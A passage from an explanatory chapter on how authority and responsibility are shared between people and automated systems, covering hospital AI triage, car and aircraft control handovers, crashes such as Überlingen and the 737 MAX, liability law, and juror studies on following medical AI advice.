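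The most serious objection to letting software decide cases alone is that nobody sees its misses. The MASAI trial could count interval cancers because it followed the women for two years, but most hospitals don't follow patients so carefully. Hospitals could instead have doctors recheck a random sample of the cases the software clears. Suppose it clears 10,000 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, and doctors recheck 5 percent of the 10,000. The sample will contain one missed patient on average, and about a third of the time it will contain none. Random checks can therefore reveal that software is failing badly, but they are poor at detecting rare misses unless the sample is very large.

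Good overall results can also hide a decline in the software's accuracy. According to *Minimal Oversight* (2026), this can happen when an organisation decides how much authority to give an AI agent based on results that people have already corrected. If staff catch nine of every ten mistakes and the software's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the final error rate rises only from 0.5 to 1 percent. If a hospital then let the software handle more cases alone, those cases would lose the corrections that had kept the final error rate low. The hospital should measure the software's error rate before anyone corrects its answers.

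The concern that doctors lose skills they no longer practise applies here too. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. This was a single before-and-after study of software that assists doctors, so it is only indirect evidence about software that takes cases away from them. But the deferral rule could make such a decline in skill worse. If doctors get fewer cases and become less accurate, their expected loss rises and the rule sends them fewer still. Each step would be correct by the rule's own figures, but the hospital could end up with doctors who can no longer check the software. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs in which automation had left operators with great responsibility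 and very little to do. To keep doctors in practice, a hospital could deliberately send them some cases that the rule would assign to the software, and accept the higher expected loss in return for having a backup.

In a hospital, someone also has to choose the costs in the rule. Montreuil and colleagues treat the consulting fees as known, which is reasonable in a mathematical paper. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study in which software removed low-risk mammograms before any radiologist saw them. At one threshold, this cut the workload by 17 percent but also removed 1 percent of the scans with cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the radiologists would do with their time, and the women being screened may disagree with managers about whether saving money justifies the risk to them.

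The cost of review can be especially easy to overlook because it looks like an accounting figure. At the original costs in the example, Cara was the only one of the three patients who saw the doctor. If managers raised the cost of a review from 1 point to 2, the doctor's total for Cara would rise to 6.2, above the software's 6.0. None of the three would then see a doctor, even though nothing about the patients, the doctor or the software had changed. Like an alert's cut-off, the cost of review therefore needs clear rules about who may change it, and clinicians and patients should have a say.

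## Handing over control while events unfold

The deferral rule works only if a case can wait until someone is free to look at it. But a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. If the lorry in front brakes hard, the driver may not see it in time, or may see it but have no time to brake. If the car brakes for her, it will probably have finished before she can object. Time pressure can therefore leave a person unable to judge, respond or refuse, even when she has the right to.

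A handover is a transfer of control between a machine and a person while a task is under way. Either of them can start it, and control can pass in either direction.

### Acting without asking

Designers of automated systems have traditionally held that a person must keep final authority over the machine. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that this principle is right in some contexts and wrong in others. It considers two mistakes a driver can make. She can fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, or start something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up behind her.

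In both cases, the car could either warn her or act. To stop the lane change, it could ignore her steering for a moment, which Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection. Or it could make the steering wheel stiffer, so that she can still change lanes if she pushes harder, which they call soft protection.

A warning to brake prevents a crash only if the computer detects the hazard, the computer detects that the driver isn't reacting, and the driver then responds to the warning. With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7 for these steps, a warning would work 66 percent of the time. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps, so it would work 94 percent of the time.

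False alarms are equally common whether the computer warns the driver or brakes the car itself, but they do more harm if it brakes, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic braking can wait longer because it doesn't need to allow for her reaction time.

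The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if a person must always be in control, the car is not allowed to take the only action that could prevent some crashes. They conclude that a machine must sometimes take authority without waiting for a person to hand it over.

Inagaki and Sheridan's probabilities show that acting prevents more crashes than warning does, but they don't settle whether drivers have a right to refuse. In simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with other colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking. They didn't fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more crashes than warnings did and the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but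 are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

That reluctance is reasonable. A driver who hasn't noticed the lorry would almost certainly want the car to brake for her, but a driver who steers into the next lane may be avoiding a child the sensors have missed. Soft protection lets her act on what she knows, though it also lets her override the car when she is wrong.

The authority for a car to brake without the driver's confirmation can be delegated in advance. The driver can agree to automatic braking when she buys the car, and a regulator can set the conditions under which it may brake. But the people in the car behind haven't agreed to this, so the regulator also has to consider the risk to them.

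### When to warn and when to brake

A simple illustration shows how a designer might choose between a warning and an action. Let q be the probability that the hazard is real, r the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time, C the loss from a crash, and F the loss from braking needlessly. If the car only warns her, the expected loss is q(1 − r)C, because she crashes only if the hazard is real and she doesn't respond in time. If the car brakes, the expected loss is (1 − q)F. Braking is better when

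q(1 − r)C > (1 − q)F.

Suppose a crash counts as 100 points of loss and needless braking as 5. The table compares two moments on the same journey, again with invented numbers.

| | Hazard is real (q) | Driver responds in time (r) | Expected loss if the car warns | Expected loss if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shape appears far ahead | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| The shape is close and in the car's path | 0.9 | 0.7 | 27 | 0.5 |

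The car should first warn the driver and later brake, because as a real hazard gets closer, the computer's confidence in the detection usually rises and the driver has less time to respond.

The inequality rearranges to q > F / (F + (1 − r)C), which has the same form as the treatment threshold for a drug. The benefit of acting is now the crash loss multiplied by the chance that the driver wouldn't have prevented the crash herself. When she has a 95 percent chance of responding in time, the car should brake only if the hazard is more likely than not to be real. The threshold falls to about 14 percent when she has a 70 percent chance, and to about 5 percent when she is asleep. The car may have good reason to act sooner for a tired driver than for an alert one on the same road.

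The calculation assumes that a driver who responds brakes for real hazards and ignores false alarms. A startled driver might brake at every warning, which would add to the expected loss from warning her. The calculation also assumes that warnings themselves cause no loss and that automatic braking always works. If automatic braking failed to prevent one crash in ten, its expected loss in the second row would rise from 0.5 to 9.5, still well below 27.

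### Matching authority to ability

Engineers on HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated vehicles, used four concepts to describe transfers of control. Ability is having the means to do a task, including enough time. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do, control is actually influencing events, and responsibility covers the duty to act well and the blame if things go wrong. The engineers' main rule was that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than either.

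The HAVEit driving system separated the authority to control the car from the authority to change who controls it. In normal driving, its software could steer and brake but could only suggest a change in how much of the driving it did. In an emergency, it could take over by itself.

Even then, the driver could take back control. The engineers acknowledged that this broke their own rule, because it let her override the car when she was least able to do so well. They kept the override because the law at the time required it.

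A handover can also fail when the driver's belief about who is driving doesn't match what the software is doing. If both are steering, they may work against each other, which is annoying but fairly easy to fix by giving the driver more control. If the driver believes the car is steering but the software has switched off, nobody is steering. HAVEit addressed this by letting the software withdraw only after it detected that the driver had taken over, for example from her hands on the wheel or pressure on a pedal.

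The rule helps identify unfair arrangements, such as one in which the software does all the driving but the person takes all the blame. It is harder to apply during a handover, because the driver's ability changes from second to second and the car can only estimate it from signs such as where she is looking.

### From the car to the driver

A car with conditional driving automation drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that do this at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a barrier between directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

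Suppose Maya is watching a film on the dashboard screen at 130 km/h when the car detects roadworks. The car must immediately ask her to take over, using a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The regulation calls this request a transition demand. The film stops while the car keeps driving. Within four seconds, the car must make the request more insistent and include a physical signal such as a vibrating seat. If Maya still doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. It normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping from 130 km/h normally takes at least nine more seconds.

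The ten-second rule doesn't guarantee Maya ten seconds of safety. If the car or its driving system has a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. The regulation also requires the sensors to see only 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. If a load falls off a lorry during the handover, the car may have to deal with it before Maya has looked up. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving throughout the handover and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. When the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must ask her to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if she never responds.

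The car must also monitor whether Maya can take over. It must treat her as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. If she counts as unavailable, the car warns her, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it must issue a takeover request. If she responds just by taking hold of the wheel, the system switches off only after confirming that she is attentive, for instance by checking that she is looking at the road. This is close to HAVEit's solution.

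The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system at any time, but a later clause lets the system reduce or suppress her steering, braking or acceleration if it detects that her action is about to cause a collision. The regulation gives the driver general authority over the car but allows the hard protection that drivers in Inagaki's simulator disliked.

Most drivers take over from an automated car within ten seconds, but some take longer. In a 2017 simulator study of 26 drivers by Eriksson and Stanton, the time to resume control in non-urgent situations ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about four and a half seconds when drivers had only been watching the road, and six when they had been reading. Drivers usually respond faster to urgent requests. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about three seconds.

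These studies mostly measure when drivers first take control, not when they drive well again. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. A driver can pass the regulation's test of attention while still working out what is around her. Simulator studies can't show how long this takes on real roads, where drivers know that a mistake could kill them but may have been idle for much longer.

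If the driver doesn't respond, stopping is safer than driving on without anyone in charge, but a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous too. The regulation requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach. A car that can't change lanes by itself may have to stop in its current lane.

Another approach is to design cars that never need the driver. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). Under the rules, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Related amendments cover vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. A passenger in such a vehicle can't take over, so the machine has to handle every emergency.

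### From the pilot to the aircraft

Aircraft can also take control from their pilots. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. When a pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his jet dived. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but the system pulled the jet up before the trainee could.

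The system's designers required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to avoid the ground. They ranked staying out of the way above avoiding the ground because fighter pilots often fly low deliberately and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system waits until almost the last moment, when the danger is nearly certain and the pilot is very unlikely to respond in time, so in the earlier calculation q is close to 1 and r is close to 0. A conscious pilot can still override the system.

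Garmin's Autoland goes further and lands the aircraft. Its first documented use in a real emergency was on December 20, 2025, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. A Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots on board suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, where people without extra oxygen can become confused and pass out within minutes, often without noticing that anything is wrong. The system activated itself and landed the plane at an airport near Denver. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* gives the altitude and reports no injuries.

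The pilots, however, were conscious. They had put on oxygen masks, and they decided to leave Autoland on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* likewise describes them as having "consciously allowed" the landing. Autoland took control without their permission, but they soon chose to let it continue.

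The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work outside tests, though one flight isn't enough to tell how often it would fail. It also shows why it is useful for people to be able to take back control. The loss of pressure was a reasonable sign that the pilots might be unable to fly, although they were able to. Because they could switch the system off, activating it needlessly would have done little harm. If the system had activated only after proof that they were unconscious, the plane might have flown for some time without anyone in control.

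### When a person and a machine give opposite orders

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for both was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main phone lines and part of his collision warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

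Seven seconds later, the automatic collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions, telling the Tupolev to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The cargo crew followed their system. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's order to descend, which he repeated because he didn't know about the automatic instructions. The planes collided 36 seconds after those instructions began, killing all 71 people on board.

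Either source of instructions could have prevented the crash if both crews had followed it, but there was no clear rule about which took priority. German investigators found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller was reasonable given their operations manual, which described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions and the automatic system as an additional aid.

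In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow the automatic instruction even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. The only exception is when following it would endanger the aircraft. This is close to Raz's pre-emption, since the instruction replaces the controller's order and the crew don't weigh one against the other.

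The rule can be justified even if a controller's judgment is sometimes better than the system's instructions. The two aircraft exchange signals, so their instructions are compatible, and neither crew has to guess what the other will do. That benefit disappears if only one crew follows the system. With half a minute left, a clear rule that is occasionally wrong can be safer than letting each crew choose whom to trust.

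### When a machine acts on a faulty sensor

Giving a machine priority is dangerous when its information is wrong and nobody can correct it in time. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, the flight-control software that relied on the sensor, pushed the plane's nose down. The captain brought it back up, but MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later, and he countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to his first officer, who corrected it less strongly, and the plane dived into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor fault. The two crashes killed 346 people.

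The Lion Air pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor it used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew had to work out what was happening while several alarms were going off. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. Investigators for the US Congress later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

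The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS because Boeing had warned airlines about it after the first crash. They used the switches to cut the power, but the plane was already going too fast for them to raise the nose with the manual wheel. When they turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The override that might have saved them earlier had become what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

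Before the 737 MAX could fly again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree too much. MCAS can now act only once each time the sensors show a steep pitch, and it can't push the nose down further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. These changes mainly reduce its authority to match the quality of its information and the crew's ability to correct MCAS.

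Boeing's engineers evidently saw the pilots as the safeguard. If a design relies on a person to stop a bad action within four seconds, its makers need to test how long ordinary crews take to respond when the fault is unexpected and other alarms are sounding.

### What the law says about the moment of transfer

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies when a person is legally responsible for how an automated car drives. Someone who could take over while an approved car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". During that time, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives, even if it runs a red light. The company that takes responsibility for the system answers to the regulator instead. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

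When the car asks its user to take over, her immunity continues for a transition period. It ends when she takes control or when the period runs out, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. The Act also protects a user who takes over in the middle of a problem the car has caused, such as heading the wrong way down a one-way street, provided she then drives with reasonable care.

To get approval, a car must give its user enough time to take over and must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't. The user can still be liable for failing to drive after the transition period, which gives her a strong reason to respond. This liability is fair only if the period is long enough for most users, and the measured takeover times suggest that a few seconds would not be. The government says it aims to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

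In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, argues that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and that regulators shouldn't underestimate how demanding it is to supervise one.

Driver assistance raises a different problem. Under the UN's rules for such systems, available on EUR-Lex, the driver formally remains responsible because the systems don't completely take over the driving. A Miami jury nevertheless held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, which is a system of this kind.

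In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), his car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The Tesla hit a parked car and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion for Summary Judgement in Wrongful Death Suit* (2025) reports that McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control, which was set to 45 mph, and that he said the car gave him no warning. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*., the system had detected the stop sign and the parked car.

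The software had the relevant information, but McGee, who had the duty to act on it, wasn't looking. If his account is right, nothing alerted him that he needed to look. Regulation 157, which doesn't cover Autopilot, requires a system to issue an immediate takeover request when the driver presses the accelerator hard enough. Such a request might have made McGee look up.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was to blame. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. McGee had admitted that he wasn't driving safely, but she held that this didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that she also ruled that a reasonable jury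 could find the design defective because drivers could turn Autopilot on where it wasn't meant to work. The crash happened on a two-lane road with an intersection, and the plaintiffs' lawyer told DW that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways.

In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and two thirds to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case is now before a federal appeals court, and in November Tesla was still asking the judges to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The injured man and Benavides Leon's estate say the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M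 Crash Verdict*).

The comparison with the UK has limits, because the British immunity concerns offences and the Florida verdict concerns compensation. But the British Act fixes the moment of transfer in advance, so a user can know whether she is responsible before anything goes wrong, whereas the Florida jury decided six years later how far a driver's mistaken reliance on the software was the company's fault. A later verdict can account for misleading advertising and poor design, but it gives a driver little guidance while he is driving. Both approaches are useful, since a company could otherwise avoid liability by labelling its system as assistance while encouraging drivers to rely on it as if it drove the car.

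### An insulin pump that hands back control

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control the glucose in their blood. Too little insulin can make them seriously ill, and too much can make them pass out or kill them. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes, and software that uses the readings to adjust an insulin pump. With most systems, the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

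Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016, was the first commercial system of this kind to adjust background insulin both up and down. Its automatic mode depended on reliable glucose readings. If readings stopped arriving, or the pump delivered its maximum or minimum dose for too long, the system alerted the user and switched to a cautious fixed rate. If the user didn't resolve the problem within 90 minutes, the system returned to manual mode, in which the pump delivered insulin at rates set in advance and the user had to correct high glucose.

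Ninety minutes is far longer than ten seconds, but the user may be asleep the whole time. The pump also can't just stop, as a car can at the side of the road, because someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can become dangerously ill. Its fallback therefore has to keep delivering insulin with less information. A fixed rate is usually safer than stopping or relying on a broken sensor, but it can't respond if the user's glucose starts to fall.

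Returning control too often is also a problem. Lal and colleagues (2019) followed 79 people who used the 670G, and about a third stopped using the automatic mode within a year, most often because of sensor problems. Some of them may have been better off managing their insulin themselves, while others could have benefited more from a system that needed less help. Later systems have reduced these interruptions.

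The patient also needs to be able to take back control. Someone who has relied on the software for years may be out of practice at working out a dose. Even an expert can't choose a safe dose without knowing what the pump has just done, because insulin keeps working for several hours. If the software gave the patient a large amount shortly before it switched to manual, a normal correction on top could be dangerous. When the pump hands back control, it should show her how much insulin is still active, her last reliable glucose reading and how old that reading is.

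## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose a hospital's software recommends giving a woman with ovarian cancer 4,500 mg of a chemotherapy drug every three weeks instead of the usual 900 mg. Nobody at the hospital can tell how the software arrived at this dose. Her doctor prescribes it anyway, and the drug seriously harms her. The doctor had the right to prescribe, but the hospital chose the software and a company built it, so the patient could reasonably want any of them to answer for the harm.

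### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Blame is a matter of moral responsibility, and since Aristotle philosophers have usually said it requires two conditions. The control condition is that the person could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The knowledge condition is that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what it might lead to. A doctor who never asked whether anyone had tested the software at high doses can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know.

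The patient may instead want an explanation. In 2007 the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If a hospital committee reviews the overdose, the doctor is the actor and the committee is the forum. She is accountable to it even if it finds she did nothing wrong. Utah's medical licensing board was a weak forum for the state's AI office, because it could question and criticise the prescribing pilots but had no formal power to stop them.

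Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept some other legal penalty. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. Someone can be liable without being blameworthy. For example, a hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of a nurse it employs, even if its managers trained and supervised her well.

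### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Spelled out for medical software, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine follows rules that it has picked up from data, and that no person wrote.
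3. So neither its manufacturer nor its user can fully predict or control what it does.
4. So neither is responsible for harm that results from this unpredictable behaviour.
5. The machine can't be responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias was mainly thinking of machines that keep learning while people use them. Many clinical models stop learning before a hospital installs them, so their developers can test the version that will be used with patients. But the developers can't foresee every output, so his argument still partly applies.

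The argument's weak point is its first premise. The company behind the retinal screening software couldn't predict which patients with eye disease would wrongly get a clear result, but it knew from its trial that about 13 in 100 would. A drunk driver doesn't know whom she will hit either, and we still blame her for taking the risk. People can therefore be responsible for releasing or using a machine that makes a certain kind of error, even if they couldn't foresee the particular error. If the risk was worth taking and they told everyone about it, perhaps nobody is to blame for the harm, but the same is true of a good drug with a rare side effect.

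A responsibility gap is more plausible when many people each know a little. For example, the developer may know that the training data included few patients on high doses, and the doctor may know that this patient is frail, but neither knows enough to see the danger.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people who talk about "the" responsibility gap are running four problems together. In the case of the overdose, they would be:

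- A culpability gap: nobody meets the conditions for blame, although the patient has suffered a harm that seems to call for it.
- A moral accountability gap: the doctor can't give the patient her reasons for the dose, because she doesn't know them.
- A public accountability gap: a public hospital can't explain to a court or an inquiry how it came to treat patients this way.
- An active responsibility gap: before the harm, the engineers, managers and doctors didn't realise that preventing it was partly their job, or weren't able or motivated to do it.

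This division is useful because the gaps have different remedies. Better records might help an inquiry without making anyone blameworthy. The active gap deserves the most attention from a hospital, because the hospital can tell a particular person to check unusual doses and so close the gap before any patient gets hurt.

Some philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists. Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Even if blaming the developer would be unfair, we can demand an explanation, expect an apology and insist that the company correct its software. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be done after such a harm. But it doesn't show that someone is always to blame, which may matter to an injured patient.

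John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps and thinks we should sometimes welcome them when we face tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients who need it may be troubled by the decision for years. If software allocates the bed, she is spared that burden. But someone still has to decide whether the software should favour the patient most likely to survive or the one who would die soonest without the bed. A committee with months to think and no patient in front of it may be better placed than the doctor to make that choice. Danaher's argument supports sparing the doctor from blame, but it doesn't justify excusing the committee from explaining its criteria.

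### Two conditions for meaningful human control

If harm without responsibility is a problem, one response is to design systems so that people keep the kind of control that makes them responsible. The demand for meaningful human control began in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the concept a philosophical definition with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about the situation. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

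Tracking concerns what would have happened if the reasons had been different. If the patient's kidneys had been failing, or if she had cared more about avoiding side effects than about a small gain in survival, the doctor and the software together should have arrived at another dose. They could do so even if the software were opaque, for example if it accounted for her kidneys while the doctor asked about her wishes and adjusted the dose. If the doctor just copies the software's number, only reasons the software already accounts for can affect the dose.

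Tracing is harder to satisfy. The doctor knows that people will hold her responsible, but she may have no idea how the software performs at high doses. The engineers may know this but regard every prescription as the doctor's responsibility. In that case nobody meets both halves of the condition. The hospital could fix this by having a cancer pharmacist study the test results and approve any dose more than twice the usual one. The pharmacist would need to know where the software had proved reliable and accept that checking it was her job, but she wouldn't need to understand its inner workings.

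On this account, a doctor can follow an opaque recommendation and still be in control if she has good evidence about how the software performs for patients like hers and would have noticed a reason not to follow it. A fivefold dose should have made any cancer doctor look for that evidence. If she prescribed it without looking, she would be at least partly to blame, even if the developer's mistake was larger.

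The two conditions come in degrees, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition doesn't tell a hospital how much understanding is enough. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, try to make the idea more concrete for medicine. They set five requirements:

- clinical judgment comes first
- nobody forces automation on clinicians
- people can trace and explain what the system does
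- patients know about its role
- clinicians keep their authority

The ban on forced automation would have helped the Californian nurse who needed a doctor's permission to dismiss a sepsis alert. But a clinician with full authority to reject an output may still not know enough to tell when she should.

### When blame lands on the wrong person

The opposite failure is to blame someone too easily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Here, blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

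One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them at a confusing moment. Accounts that blame only pilot error leave out the people who designed that arrangement.

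People in crumple zones are sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. It was fair to blame Vasquez, who had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, but unfair that so little of the blame reached the people who had left a bored human as the only safeguard.

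Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. A clinician is easy to identify, has insurance, and made the last decision before the harm. The developer is further removed from the harm, and its fault is harder to prove. According to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, and opaque software makes it difficult to establish what caused an error. A patient with little money for lawyers may therefore sue the clinician even if the developer could have prevented the harm more easily.

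Some clinicians worry about who would be accountable for a misdiagnosis involving AI, but surveys differ on how many. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four studies in which 132 of 275 respondents raised this concern. The share ranged from 12 percent in one study to 85 percent in another, so the pooled figure is a poor estimate for doctors in general.

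### How jurors judge the dose

Whether clinicians become liability sinks depends partly on jurors, who decide many malpractice trials in the United States. In the 2019 paper that presented the case of the woman with ovarian cancer, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen expected the law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on a representative sample of American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of the story, in which the software recommended either the usual or the unusual dose and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. About a third of those who finished failed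 the comprehension checks and were excluded, leaving 1,356, but including them gave similar results.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with new samples of American and German adults. They added German physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less risk of liability.

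| Who judged | Usual dose advised, doctor accepts | Usual dose advised, doctor rejects | Unusual dose advised, doctor accepts | Unusual dose advised, doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults (2023) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults (2023) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians (2023–24) | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

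All four groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected advice to give the usual dose. That doctor went against both the software and common practice, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose helps separate the two. In the 2020 study, doctors scored 1.22 points higher when the software had recommended the dose they gave, whether it was the usual dose or the unusual one. Giving the usual dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68 points. Jurors therefore seemed to care more about whether the doctor had followed the software than whether she had followed common practice.

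By 2023 the software's support was worth only 0.42 points to American participants, about a third of the earlier figure. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern held, but a lawyer would also want to know that the effect had shrunk. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in public attitudes.

A doctor who gets a recommendation for standard care has a clear legal reason to accept it. If the software recommends something unusual, she has no comparable legal reason to accept or reject it, and she can use her own judgment. So Price and his co-authors were too pessimistic, at least about how potential jurors and medical experts would react.

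The incentive to accept standard advice can still harm patients. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed as well as on how jurors would react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recommends the usual dose, which harms 10 percent of patients like this one, and the doctor thinks another dose would harm only 6 percent. If the patient were harmed, jurors would blame her 30 percent of the time for following the software and 60 percent of the time for overriding it. If every harmed patient sues, her risk of losing a lawsuit is 3 percent with the usual dose and 3.6 percent with the dose she thinks is safer.

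### How jurors judge a missed bleed

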